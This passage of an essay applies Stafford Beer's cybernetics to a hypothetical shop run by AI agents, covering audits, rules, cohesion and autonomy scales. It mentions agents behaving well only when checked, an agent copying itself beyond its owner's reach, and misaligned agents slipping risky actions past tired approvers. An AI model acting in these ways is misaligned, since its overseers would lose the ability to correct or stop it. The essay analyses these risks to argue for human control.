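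Software companies save on review in the same way. Cursor, whose agents write and run code, uses an AI classifier to allow or block their actions, but reports that only a small share of actions need its review. Many of the others are already on lists of permitted commands or run in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake can do little damage. This is Cursor's account of its own product, and computer commands are easier to list than customers' complaints.

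Rules also need interpretation. When Cursor tested its classifier, it looked for cases with inconsistent results, where the classifier might allow the same case six times and block it four times. This inconsistency usually meant that the policy or the classifier's instructions were too vague. Similarly, under a rule to refund damaged goods, an agent must still decide whether a scratch counts as damage. If one in ten of the cases supposedly settled by the shop's rules needs such judgement, the agents must make another 5,700 decisions an hour, and the share of decisions left to their discretion rises from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

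### Sampled audits

Audits can influence decisions that the auditor never sees. Suppose the owner uses her 30 judgements an hour on a random sample. In an eight-hour day she examines 240 of the 480,000 decisions. If one decision in a hundred is faulty, her chance of finding at least one fault that day is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or 91 per cent, and if one in a thousand is faulty, it is 21 per cent. If the agents make a single disastrous decision, her chance of catching it is 0.05 per cent.

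Random audits are therefore good at finding common faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones. They may work better on AI agents than on people in one respect. When all 1,000 agents run on the same model, the others are likely to share a fault found in one, so finding it once may let the owner correct them all.

Audits also deter people from cheating. If an auditor checks one claim in 2,000, a person who would gain €1 by cheating must expect a penalty of more than €2,000 for honesty to be the better choice. Even with people, deterrence has limits, and Beer named tax evasion as a problem that the law did not have enough variety to regulate. An AI agent may not respond to penalties unless its training has given it something like a reason to avoid them. If it can tell when someone is checking, it might also behave well only during checks.

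However well audits work, the units still make 99.95 per cent of the decisions, usually before any audit takes place. Audits give the owner a better idea of how the units use their discretion, but do not reduce it.

### Checks that cost less than the work

The figure of 30 judgements an hour assumes that the owner needs two minutes for each case. Checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. An agent may search for an hour to find a supplier with a rare brake pad, but one telephone call can confirm that the pad is in stock. If the average check took twelve seconds, she could make 300 an hour, and the units' discretion would fall only from 99.95 to 99.5 per cent. To check everything, she could spend only 0.06 seconds on each decision.

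A program can work at that speed. It could check every promised delivery date against the couriers' timetables and block the impossible ones. If a fifth of all decisions were delivery promises, and the timetable fully settled whether each was acceptable, the program would settle 12,000 cases an hour and leave about 80 per cent of decisions to the agents' discretion.

The program works because someone can write down beforehand what makes a delivery date acceptable. Such checks therefore cover much the same cases as rules and miss similar ones. A possible date may still be useless to a customer with a race on Saturday. And the owner might need nearly as long to check an agent's advice about a frame from 1987 as the agent took to work it out.

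### Combining the methods

An owner would use several of these methods together. Suppose rules fully determine 90 per cent of all decisions, including 90 per cent of the irreversible ones. That leaves 48 of the 480 irreversible decisions an hour open. If she can check one a minute, she can judge all 48, provided the sorting is perfect. The AI units then use their own judgement to settle the other 5,952 open decisions an hour, about 10 per cent of the total, all of which are reversible.

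On those favourable assumptions, the units do not need discretion over most of their decisions. Most regulation still happens in the units, because they recognise which rule applies and carry out the response. This fits Kant's description of Beer's levels, in which each level handles the variety it is responsible for and escalates or delegates as needed. Beer's argument therefore firmly supports the conclusion that most regulation must happen in the units, but it supports a weaker conclusion about how much discretion they need.

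The favourable assumptions hold only while conditions resemble those for which the owner wrote her rules. Suppose a large supplier goes bankrupt, and for one afternoon the rules settle only half of the decisions. Each hour, the rules now leave 240 irreversible cases unsettled, and she can check 60. The other 180 must wait or be settled by the units, along with 29,760 reversible ones. If the agents have only the authority they need on an ordinary day, much of the shop will stop while she works through the queue. How much discretion the units need therefore depends on the worst afternoon the shop has to survive as well as the average one.

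## Autonomy over means, over goals and over continued existence

When a supplier goes bankrupt, the German group needs authority to buy brake pads elsewhere. It less clearly needs authority to stop selling brake pads, or to hold back money so that the owner cannot close the group. People who discuss autonomy often confuse these three powers, and Beer used one word for all of them.

Beer used "autonomy" to mean responsibility for one's own regulation, which is more modest than the Greek word's rough meaning, "a law unto itself". An autonomous branch mainly keeps conditions inside the body or the firm steady so that the brain or the board can pursue its policy. In a factory, for example, it keeps costs, quality and stocks within a tolerable range.

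Beer thought the usual account of the sleeper's reflex was too simple, because higher centres either influence the response or need to be informed of it. Breathing is a better example. It continues without attention and adjusts to the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood, but a person can decide at any moment to hold her breath, and the automatic system compensates afterwards.

In his recorded talk, Beer called autonomy "a relative thing and not an absolute thing" and compared it to viability, which does not require total independence either. Writing about firms that promise to respect the autonomy of the companies they buy, he insisted that the term "does not mean zero interference". A unit can therefore be autonomous in his sense even if someone above it can overrule any of its decisions.

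### Three kinds of authority

A unit with authority over means chooses how to do a task that someone else has set. If the owner wants every German customer to have an answer within a day, the group decides which agent answers and in what order. A unit with authority over goals can also choose or revise what it is trying to achieve, for example by putting repair advice ahead of sales. A unit with authority over its continued existence can secure that existence and the resources it needs, by building up a reserve or, at the extreme, by refusing to close.

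Whether something is a means or a goal depends on the level. Higher German sales are a means for the owner, who wants to keep old bicycles on the road, but a goal for the German group. When the group chooses its own means, these become goals for its subagents. The group still cannot change the goals it received unless it has authority over goals.

Authority over continued existence also varies in degree. A group that pays its own software bill from a budget the owner can cancel has a little of it, while one that could copy itself to a server she cannot access would have taken nearly all of it.

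A fully viable unit in Beer's sense has all three kinds of autonomy, since it has its own System Five for policy and can exist independently. Beer also made each division of a firm responsible for three kinds of planning. Programming starts from what the division achieves now, which he called its actuality. Planning by objectives aims at its capability, which is what it could do now with the same resources. Normative planning aims at its potentiality, which is what it could do if it developed those resources and removed constraints. A division that does the last two kinds of planning sets its own objectives.

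But Beer did not give divisions a right to continue. A division "does what it likes" as long as it remains part of the whole, and the others may ask it to go into liquidation. In his talk he described System Three closing a profitable unit because the money would earn more elsewhere. A unit may therefore be viable, in that it could survive alone, and still lack the authority to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. It rates what an agent can do on five levels, and an organisation uses the rating as one input when deciding how much autonomy to allow the agent.

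Beer noticed that divisional managers who fear closure often turn aggressive towards other divisions, even when all the evidence favours cooperation. He compared them to a heart with a mind of its own, which worries that the body's behaviour will give it a thrombosis and begins to suspect the blameless liver and kidneys. He was describing people with careers to lose, so showing that AI units react this way would require separate evidence.

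### Does regulation require more than a choice of means?

Taken alone, the argument from variety supports only authority over means. It implies that units must choose most of their responses to disturbances, but not that they must choose their goals. Ashby made this distinction by separating the controller, who picks the target, from the regulator, which deals with the disturbances.

Beer's examples from the body fit this narrow reading. In Priban and Fincham's analysis of breathing, which Beer adopted, the highest level sets the effort and timing of the next breath. Two lower levels work out the details and report back only what matters for the next prediction. The lungs and heart are autonomous in that they absorb a great deal of variety this way, but they don't set the body's goals, and they aren't viable because they cannot live outside it.

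A 1983 journal article, which Beer quoted with approval, gives one reason to think that units need more. It warned that a subsidiary may well stop operating successfully if it loses any of the five functions, for example if it is no longer allowed to invest its surplus or sell its own products. Suppose the Spanish group is not allowed to look ahead, and nobody else follows the Spanish market. The group could answer every message well and still stock up on rim brakes while its customers switch to disc brakes.

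Disturbances can also bring goals into conflict. Suppose the owner tells the groups to keep every delivery promise and to spend no more than €6 per parcel, and then a couriers' strike raises the price to €9. No choice of means satisfies both instructions, so someone must decide which one to break.

The owner can keep such decisions for herself only if they are rare enough. In the example of 1,000 agents making 60,000 decisions an hour, she could judge 30. That is enough to settle every conflict between goals if one decision in 2,000 raises one. If one in 100 does, there are 600 an hour, and she can settle only one in twenty. Her burden is probably lighter than this, because a strike, for example, raises the same question about thousands of parcels, and she needs to answer it only once. She can also rank her goals beforehand, such as by putting promises before costs. The units would still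 have to settle conflicts that are both new and urgent.

A third reason is that a unit may damage its own future while doing exactly what it was told. Beer measured productivity as actuality divided by capability, latency as capability divided by potentiality, and performance as the product of the two. (He inverted the fractions for quantities such as cost, where less is better.) Suppose the French group answers 600 messages a day, could answer 800 with its present resources, and could answer 1,000 if it developed them. If it drops some spare agents and training, its capability might fall to 650.

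| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 600/800 = 75% | 600/650 = 92% |
| Latency | 800/1,000 = 80% | 650/1,000 = 65% |
| Performance | 600/1,000 = 60% | 600/1,000 = 60% |

A group ordered to raise productivity would appear to have succeeded when it had only become less able to grow. Beer blamed irresponsible cost-cutters for this trick, which harms their companies a few years later.

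The three reasons show that someone must look ahead, rank the goals and maintain the resources, but the unit need not do this itself. The shop's research agent could follow the Spanish market, and the lead agent could watch the French group's latency as well as its productivity. A subsidiary that loses its sales function fails only if nobody else sells for it.

The use of short-lived agents also suggests that agents don't need to be fully viable. If the subagent that looks up brake pads for old frames crashes, the group starts another. Beer wrote that the larger system needs an element to do its job, but it doesn't matter which element does it. A firm can replace an employee who leaves unless he has something nobody else can supply. The owner can make her agents easier to replace by storing their notes on suppliers and customers in the shop's own files. The shop then keeps that knowledge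 when an agent is gone, and nobody needs to give an agent a stake in its own survival.

In the Spanish team, the mechanic can set the goals and argue for the budget while his four agents choose the means. The team can then be viable even though none of the agents is. This falls short of Beer's model but does not violate any law about variety. When the mechanic is away, a deputy could revise the goals just as well as agents with authority over goals could.

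The argument from variety therefore supports giving an AI unit authority over means and limited authority over goals when a conflict cannot wait, but not authority over its own continued existence. The unit can do most of the regulating without being fully viable, as long as the layer above supplies the functions it lacks.

### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed many scales of AI autonomy, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) found no standard way to classify or measure it. The paper's own scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control.

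*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several scales, on which the same number can mean quite different things. At level 4, a car deals with its own failures on one scale, an AI acts first and informs a person afterwards on another, and a model completes a task that takes a day on a third. The third scale measures capability, whereas the second concerns permission.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present a scale that keeps the two apart. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. The table applies their levels to the search for a new brake pad supplier.

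| Level | User's role | How the search goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner searches, and the agent summarises a supplier's terms when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks for her preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a supplier and asks her only to sign off or to remove an obstacle |
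| 5 | Observer | The agent picks a supplier and orders, and she can only read the log or switch it off |

The user may be another AI agent, so the scale also describes how the lead agent treats the German group. A very capable agent is at a low level if it must ask before each step, and a weak agent can work alone on a simple task.

At every level the user makes the original request, so the scale mainly measures authority over means. At level 5 she also loses the power to change the goal once work has begun. The agent still can't decide whether it keeps running, because she keeps the off-switch. It is less independent than one of Beer's divisions, which makes policy for itself. But the user also has less control than Beer's board, which can overrule a single decision without stopping everything.

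*Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Whether that is true depends on the scale used. No agent performs all tasks without oversight, but the shop's owner could already put an ordinary agent at level 5 by keeping only a log and an off-switch.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level by running it without help and then adding user involvement until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its level. This partly brings capability back into the measure, because an incompetent agent that nobody supervises would fail without help and receive a low level, even though it operates alone every day. Their other proposal, a certificate from an outside body that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, is closer to a permission. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's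 tools or surroundings changed.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, classifies agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls an agent fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

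This scale and the one based on the user's role can rate the same agent differently. An agent that pays suppliers all night with nobody watching, but uses only the tools its developer gave it, is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale and one step below the top of Mitchell and colleagues'. A coding agent that asks for approval before running each new program is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it could count as fully autonomous or not, depending on how strictly one reads "predefined constraints".

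Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and the news, and sorted them under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how benefits and risks change with the level of autonomy. Some benefits grow, including assistance and efficiency, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. Below the top level, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block its contact with outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes and runs its own code, and may create breaches that nobody foresaw or override human control. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset these harms, and recommend agents that people keep some control over.

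They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The example strongly supports a human veto over rare and irreversible acts, but it has little bearing on refunds and delivery dates, where the owner can't check most decisions.

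Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each level of autonomy, but they did not measure how much each level adds, or how often people doing the same work make comparable mistakes. Without such figures, one cannot tell at which level the risks begin to outweigh the benefits.

Some people who favour full autonomy think it would help us understand human intelligence or correct human errors, and others think artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by its nature. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. Feng and colleagues defend their own top level of autonomy, which still includes an off-switch, on narrower grounds. They argue that a user who cannot understand very complex information may add errors by intervening, and that a closed test environment limits the harm an agent can do.

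Mitchell and colleagues most want to preserve people's ability to say "no". Beer's autonomous divisions preserve it, and so does breathing, which normally runs by itself but can be held at will. One can therefore accept Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion and still let the German group choose nearly all its means, as long as the group cannot prevent the owner from stopping it.

It is harder to make sure that her "no" has any effect when she sees one decision in 2,000. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent could use this to get risky actions through. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

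### How much agents decide in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of who chooses goals and who chooses means. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

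Claude's 30 per cent share of planning decisions probably overstates its authority over goals, because those decisions include which approach to take, which is often a choice of means. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation. These agents account for a substantial share of use and may well decide more for themselves.

The people who knew most about a task also got more work out of each instruction. An expert's prompt led to about twelve actions by Claude, and a novice's to five. Sessions ended in verified success 28 to 33 per cent of the time when the user had at least intermediate knowledge, and 15 per cent of the time when the user was a novice. Anthropic compared work of similar kind and value, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways. The results suggest that someone who can state a goal precisely and recognise when the agent has missed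 it can safely leave more of the means to the agent.

In its earlier study of autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks capability was not the only cause and users' growing trust may be another. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a choice.

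New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason for stopping was to offer users a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

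AI now helps scientists at Google DeepMind design, train and debug its successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this a major factor in its growing capabilities. But AI can contribute a lot to research without having authority over goals. It can greatly speed up the work by choosing good means while people still decide what to work on.

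## Cohesion: what the whole takes back from its parts

Units that pursue the goal they were given, and choose only their own means, can still get in each other's way. Beer's example is a steelmaking firm whose departments work in sequence, from ore to watch spring. The manager of a department in the middle wants the department before hers to send a steady 10 tonnes an hour, to keep her machines busy. That department's manager replies that everything will arrive on Friday afternoon. He has other customers and can't afford to make her steel at 10 tonnes an hour. Her own customers want deliveries on days that suit them.

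In a forty-hour week, 400 tonnes would arrive at once. She could store them and use them over the following week, but she would hold an average of 200 tonnes in stock. If the firm won't pay for that, at least one department has to give up a schedule that suits it.

Cohesion is the units' holding together as one system, and it requires limits on what each unit may do. It differs from command. If the bicycle shop's lead agent ordered every group to cut its stock by a tenth, the German group might drop the chains it supplies to the French group. A firm can also hold together with few orders. *The VSM Guide* (Walker, 2020) describes the British co-operative Suma, which had about 35 workers in 1985 and still tried to settle everything at a weekly meeting. The meeting had become a shambles, but the members rejected management by obedience. Walker, who worked there, asked Beer whether the viable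 system model required such management at any point, and Beer said no. Walker reports that Suma then built an effective structure based on individual freedom, though he is judging his own project.

Agreement isn't enough for cohesion either. Both steel managers may want the firm to prosper, but they clash because their order books differ. Conversely, the French and German groups can disagree about whether electric bicycles are worth selling and still share a warehouse without trouble.

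Cohesion also does not guarantee alignment. Three groups that keep perfectly to a shared calendar are cohesive, but they are misaligned if they promise impossible delivery dates. Without such a calendar, groups may over-order even when each wants exactly what the owner wants.

### Coordination, money and audit

Suppose the three groups share a stockroom that is 100 brake pads short. Each group orders 100 extra, so the room ends up with 200 too many. Each then cuts its next order by 200, which leaves the room 400 short, and the next correction leaves it 800 over. The error doubles and changes sign every time, although each group is responding sensibly to what it sees. If each group corrected only a third of the gap, the first correction would bring the stock to the right level.

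Beer gave System Two the job of damping such oscillations. A rule to correct a third of the gap is enough here, and it leaves every group free to decide what to sell, to whom and at what price. The lead agent could also stop the oscillation by placing all the orders itself, but then it would need to know everything the groups know about their customers.

A school timetable works in the same way. Suppose five classes each choose one of five rooms every hour. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations (11.6 bits), and only 120 of them (6.9 bits) give every class a room to itself. If the teachers chose at random, they would avoid a clash about 4 per cent of the time. To keep the classes apart, the school has to remove 4.7 bits of choice. A printed timetable removes all 11.6 bits by assigning every room, but it lets the teachers decide what to teach. An order that also fixed the content of each lesson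 would prevent no further clashes and would leave the teachers much less freedom.

Beer had never met a teacher who felt victimised by a timetable. A teacher who has to see the dentist can use it to find a colleague with a free period and ask for cover. Beer had learned the value of such a service at 23, as a production controller in a steelworks. Older managers would not take orders from him, but they saw that somebody had to sort out the muddle. Their acceptance suggests that they thought the service was worth the limits it placed on them.

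Coordination also carries some authority, which System Two gets from System Three. The difference between coordination and command can be small. Beer counted a railway's timetable as coordination but its signals as command, because a driver who ignores a signal may cause a crash.

System Three takes back more when it allocates resources, because it decides what a unit has to work with. Suppose the German group earns €1,200 on a stock budget of €10,000, and the Spanish group could earn €1,800 with the same money. The lead agent then has a reason to move the budget even though the German group is profitable. Linear programming is a mathematical method for dividing limited resources in the best way. Beer placed it in System Three because only System Three has the overall view.

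Audits leave decisions with the unit, but the unit can no longer decide what its supervisor sees. Beer's appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985) describes System Three Star, the audit channel, as sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations. The lead agent might, for example, read every message the French group sent last Tuesday instead of the group's summary.

A single concern, such as safety, may need several of these methods. In his recorded talk, Beer put safety laws under command and safety checks under audit. He put a common understanding of safe practice under System Two, so that nobody sends a worker without a hard hat into a department where rocks fall.

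### The first axiom of management

Beer stated the balance between the units and the whole as an equation, which he called the first axiom of management. For n operational units, the horizontal varieties H add up to the same total as the vertical varieties V of six components of cohesion:

H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₆

Horizontal variety is the variety the units generate when they deal with their own customers and suppliers. Vertical variety is the variety in the connections between units, or between the units and their common management. The table gives an example from the shop for each vertical component.

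| Vertical component | Example |
|---|---|
| Command: binding rules | The lead agent forbids the sale of a recalled brake lever |
| Command: resources and accountability | Each group gets a monthly budget and answers for its results |
| Coordination (System Two) | The groups share a purchasing calendar |
| Audit (System Three Star) | The lead agent reads a full day of French messages |
| Links between operations | The German group supplies chains to the French group |
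| Links through the environment | Customers near the border compare French and German prices |

The appendix lists two command channels without describing them. The division in the table fits what Beer wrote elsewhere about System Three. He once told an audience that there were six vertical lines but could find only five, because he had forgotten System Two.

Together, the six components have to absorb whatever the units do that could break up the whole. If one component absorbs less, the others have to absorb more. In a shop without a purchasing calendar, for example, the lead agent will have to give more orders unless the groups coordinate among themselves.

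The axiom makes more sense if we count only the variety that the whole can't tolerate. Suppose each of the three country groups has eight ways of buying stock (3 bits), so that together they have 512 joint patterns (9 bits). Taken literally, the axiom would require the six components to remove all 9 bits, which would leave only one pattern and give the groups no discretion over buying. If the shop can tolerate 64 of the 512 patterns, the components have to remove only 3 bits. The calendar might remove 2 and the groups' direct dealings half a bit, which leaves half a bit for the other four components to remove.

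To test the axiom, someone would have to list the units' possible states in advance, decide which of them the whole can tolerate, and then measure how many states each component rules out, without counting any exclusion twice. The measurements must not depend on whether the firm survived. Otherwise, every firm that fell apart would by definition have had too little vertical variety, and every survivor would have had enough. In practice, Beer often judged variety by eye. He thought it obvious, for example, that three men with a planning board could not schedule a whole steelworks.

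AI units should make such a test easier, because an experimenter can run the same agents through the same week of messages twice, once with the calendar and once without it. If the shop is equally orderly both times, the axiom predicts that the other five components will absorb more variety in the run without the calendar, by about the amount the calendar absorbed in the other run. If they don't, either the axiom is wrong or someone miscounted the variety.

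### The law of cohesion

The law of cohesion applies a similar balance to two adjacent levels. Let the shop be level x and the country groups level y. Beer stated that the System One variety accessible to System Three at level x equals the total variety disposed by the metasystems at level y. The same must hold for every other pair of adjacent levels, such as the German group and any viable units inside it.

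The lead agent should be able to tell apart as many options in each group as that group's own management chooses among. Suppose the management of each of the three groups chooses among 16 combinations of pricing policy and stock plan, which is 4 bits per group and 12 bits in total. If the lead agent can tell apart only four combinations per group from its reports, it has access to 6 bits. The shop could then ask for fuller reports or allow the groups fewer combinations.

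A test would require counting both the combinations that each group's management actually uses and those that the lead agent can distinguish and act on. It would also have to show that levels with a large mismatch between these counts hold together less well than levels without one. So far, the law identifies the right things to measure but provides no way to measure them.

Beer used the law to explain why buying a company means interfering with it, whatever the buyer has promised. The connections between the two levels inevitably take up some of the subsidiary's variety. Beer thought that if the buyer leaves all of that variety intact, the buyer is very likely to face a reverse takeover bid. Researchers could check this claim more easily than the equation, by comparing outcomes for buyers that interfered a lot with outcomes for those that interfered little.

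In his recorded talk, Beer put the law differently, saying that one should restrict variety only as much as the identity of the whole requires. This is good advice, but it does not follow from the equation. If the groups' managements settled nothing and the lead agent could reach nothing through them, the equation would hold because both sides would be zero, yet the groups would have no autonomy. An owner who wanted to follow the advice would first have to decide what would show that the shop no longer worked as a whole. She could then lift one restriction at a time and check for those signs.

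### A sum rule for ten units

Bar-Yam's work on complexity gives a simple way to calculate the trade-off. If ten agents each choose one of four equally likely discounts, each agent has 2 bits of variety.

If the ten agents choose independently among four discounts, they have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint patterns, which is 20 bits, but each move involves only one agent. If all ten always choose the same discount, they have only four patterns, or 2 bits, but each move involves all ten. If they form five pairs, and both agents in a pair always choose the same discount, they have 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits, and each move involves two agents.

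A complexity profile shows how much information there is at each scale, where scale means roughly how many units act together. The area under the profile is the sum of these amounts over all scales.

| Arrangement | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Each scale from 3 to 10 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent agents | 20 bits | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Five locked pairs | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 | 20 |
| Ten agents locked together | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 20 |

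The area is always 20 because it equals the sum of the agents' separate varieties, 10 × 2 bits, however the agents depend on one another. Bar-Yam first stated this sum rule formally in *Multiscale Complexity / Entropy*. It implies that any complexity the agents gain at larger scales reduces what they can do separately by the same amount.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, calculate the profile by cutting the system up step by step. At scale 1, the complexity is the joint variety of all the units. They then cut the system into two parts, and the complexity at scale 2 is the number of bits the two parts share. For each further scale, they cut one of the existing parts in two, until every unit is separate. For the five pairs, a good first cut puts one member of each pair on either side. The two sides then share all 10 bits, and the parts separated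 by later cuts share none.

The result depends on where the cuts fall. If the early cuts kept all the partners together, the profile of the five pairs would show nothing at scales 2 to 5, then 2 bits at each scale from 6 to 10. The area would still be 20, but the profile would wrongly suggest moves by six or more agents. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore recommend cutting between units that share a lot of information. Bar-Yam's older measure did not depend on the cuts, but it could give a negative complexity at some scales.

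### Enough variety at every scale

Ashby's law compares the total variety of a system with that of its environment. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, extended the law to account for how many components have to act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam proved a version of this multi-scale law for their profiles. Under this version, a system that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, provided that both are divided in the same way. Matching means that no unit is in the same state under two conditions that require different responses from it.

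Two people who can't cooperate, for example, may be able to move many objects separately but not a couch. Their behaviour has enough variety, but at the wrong scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also point out that a single national education policy fails towns with different needs, while towns that each set their own trade policy fail for the opposite reason. Similarly, the ten independent agents could not make a joint offer to a supplier that deals only with all ten at once. The ten locked agents could, but they could not offer a different discount in each of ten towns.

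Not every small disturbance needs a response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) describes a system that simply deflects fine-scale impacts, as a surface deflects raindrops. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam allow for this by counting only the conditions that require different responses.

The sum rule assumes that each unit's own variety stays fixed. Suppose each of the ten agents must choose one of four local discounts and also join in one of four common offers. Each agent then needs 4 × 4 = 16 options, or 4 bits. The joint variety is 22 bits (20 for the local choices and 2 for the common one), and there are 2 bits at each scale from 2 to 10. The area doubles to 40, and the agents can coordinate without losing any local choice.

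Units therefore give up less autonomy for cohesion when they become more capable. A new tool may give an AI agent the extra options quickly, whereas a person might need months of training. But more options give the agent more ways to go wrong, and an owner who can judge only one decision in 2,000 will see few of the mistakes.

The rule also leaves out causes. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's 2022 version of the paper, two unconnected thermostats may switch on together only because both rooms happen to get cold at once. Ten agents that run on the same AI model may likewise all cut their prices on the same day without coordinating. Their profile would look like a cohesive team's, even if the shop needed them to do different things.

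Finally, the multi-scale law gives only a necessary condition for success. An arrangement that violates it will fail, but a shop may have enough variety at every scale and still choose the wrong discounts.

### How cohesion fails

Units with too little coordination can harm one another. The 1983 journal article that Beer quoted warned that without System Two, units may fight over resources until their activity becomes self-defeating. Suppose a supplier has 300 rear derailleurs left and sells them to the highest bidder. The shop's three country groups bid against one another and push the price from €40 to €55, so the shop pays €4,500 more than it needed to. The group that wins may still report a success. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI agents do this to one another.

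Cohesion can also fail at the top. Under Beer's second axiom, the variety disposed by System Three, which manages the present, equals that disposed by System Four, which looks outward and ahead. Under his third, System Five deals with the leftover variety. If System Four is missing, nothing balances the demands of the present, and System Five can collapse into System Three.

Beer warned about this return to day-to-day management. Senior managers feel uncomfortable with no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong below, they start working on a problem they understand well and never return to their own job. Beer compared the resulting organisation to a decerebrate cat, an animal without the use of its higher brain. It is fed through a vein and kicks when prodded, but it can't plan or exercise will and judgement.

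The shop's owner might respond to a bad week by reading only complaints about refunds. She has time for sixty messages a day, and these complaints take up all sixty. She doesn't see the research agent's warning that the main courier will stop carrying batteries in March, so she may be unprepared when the batteries stop arriving, even if every refund is handled perfectly.

Beer named Hitler and, to a lesser degree, Churchill as leaders who tried to run everything, because both interfered with the generals who were supposed to be running the war. Liverpool John Moores University's *Falcondale Collection*, a catalogue of Beer's recorded talks, notes his claim that every major business failure he had come across depended deeply on a breakdown between Systems Three and Four. The pattern is striking, but it comes from one consultant's memory of firms he already saw through his own model. One would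 also need to know how many successful firms had the same breakdown.

Beer's explanation in terms of comfort does not apply to a lead agent, because it has no earlier job to retreat to. It could still fail in the same way if it always dealt with urgent messages before the research agent's reports. The owner can guard against this by reserving some of the lead agent's time for the reports, or by having the research agent write directly to her. Beer recommended a shared room where the people from Systems Three, Four and Five work together.

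Someone at the top also needs a way to notice trouble without running everything. Beer advised managers to watch for instability, because a process usually becomes unstable before it fails. He also advised Uruguay's president after the country's military government had ended, and the president asked for daily figures on bus tickets, milk and electricity. According to Beer, the president learned from a jump in electricity use after three months that people were going back to work, about nine months before the newspapers reported that his policies were succeeding. Electricity use can also rise in a cold winter, so he was relying on his judgement as well as the figure. For the shop, a daily count of the orders that each group cancels or reverses might serve the same purpose. If the count rose suddenly, the owner would know that the groups were over-correcting again and could check the purchasing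 calendar before the stockroom had 800 brake pads too many.

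## How much autonomy to leave: Beer's answer and the economics of delegation

Cohesion takes some freedom from an owner's units, so she has to decide how much to leave them. Beer's answer was as much as they can have without endangering the whole. *Stafford Beer* (Corfield, 2023), a page of notes on management cybernetics, lists as a prerequisite of viability that a system should develop maximum autonomy in its parts, "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". Corfield puts this under the law of cohesion but gives no source for the wording. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer wrote that the metasystem must intervene to some degree, but "should make only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness".

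The 1979 wording both requires and limits intervention, so an owner who left her groups entirely alone would break the rule. It is also only advice to managers, whereas Corfield's version makes maximum autonomy a condition of survival. That stronger claim is doubtful, because many firms restrict their branches more than they need to and still survive for decades.

Even the weaker rule rarely gives a single answer. Suppose the bicycle shop would go bankrupt if it lost more than €30,000 in a month. The owner could let each of the three country groups risk €10,000, or let the German group risk €20,000 and the others €5,000 each. Both arrangements are maximal, since she can't raise any group's limit without endangering the shop. To choose between them, she has to know what each group would do with the money.

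She also has to decide how small a risk counts as no threat. If she gave each group €10,500, the shop would go bankrupt only if all three lost more than €9,000 in the same month. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of such a loss and the groups fail independently, that would happen in one month in a million. If all three run on the same AI model and tend to fail together, it could happen in nearly one month in a hundred. How much autonomy she can give one unit therefore depends on how similar the others are to it.

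Finally, Beer's rule applies only to threats to survival, not to ordinary waste. A group that loses €200 a month on badly chosen stock does not threaten the shop, so the rule gives the owner no reason to interfere.

### Computing the right amount of freedom

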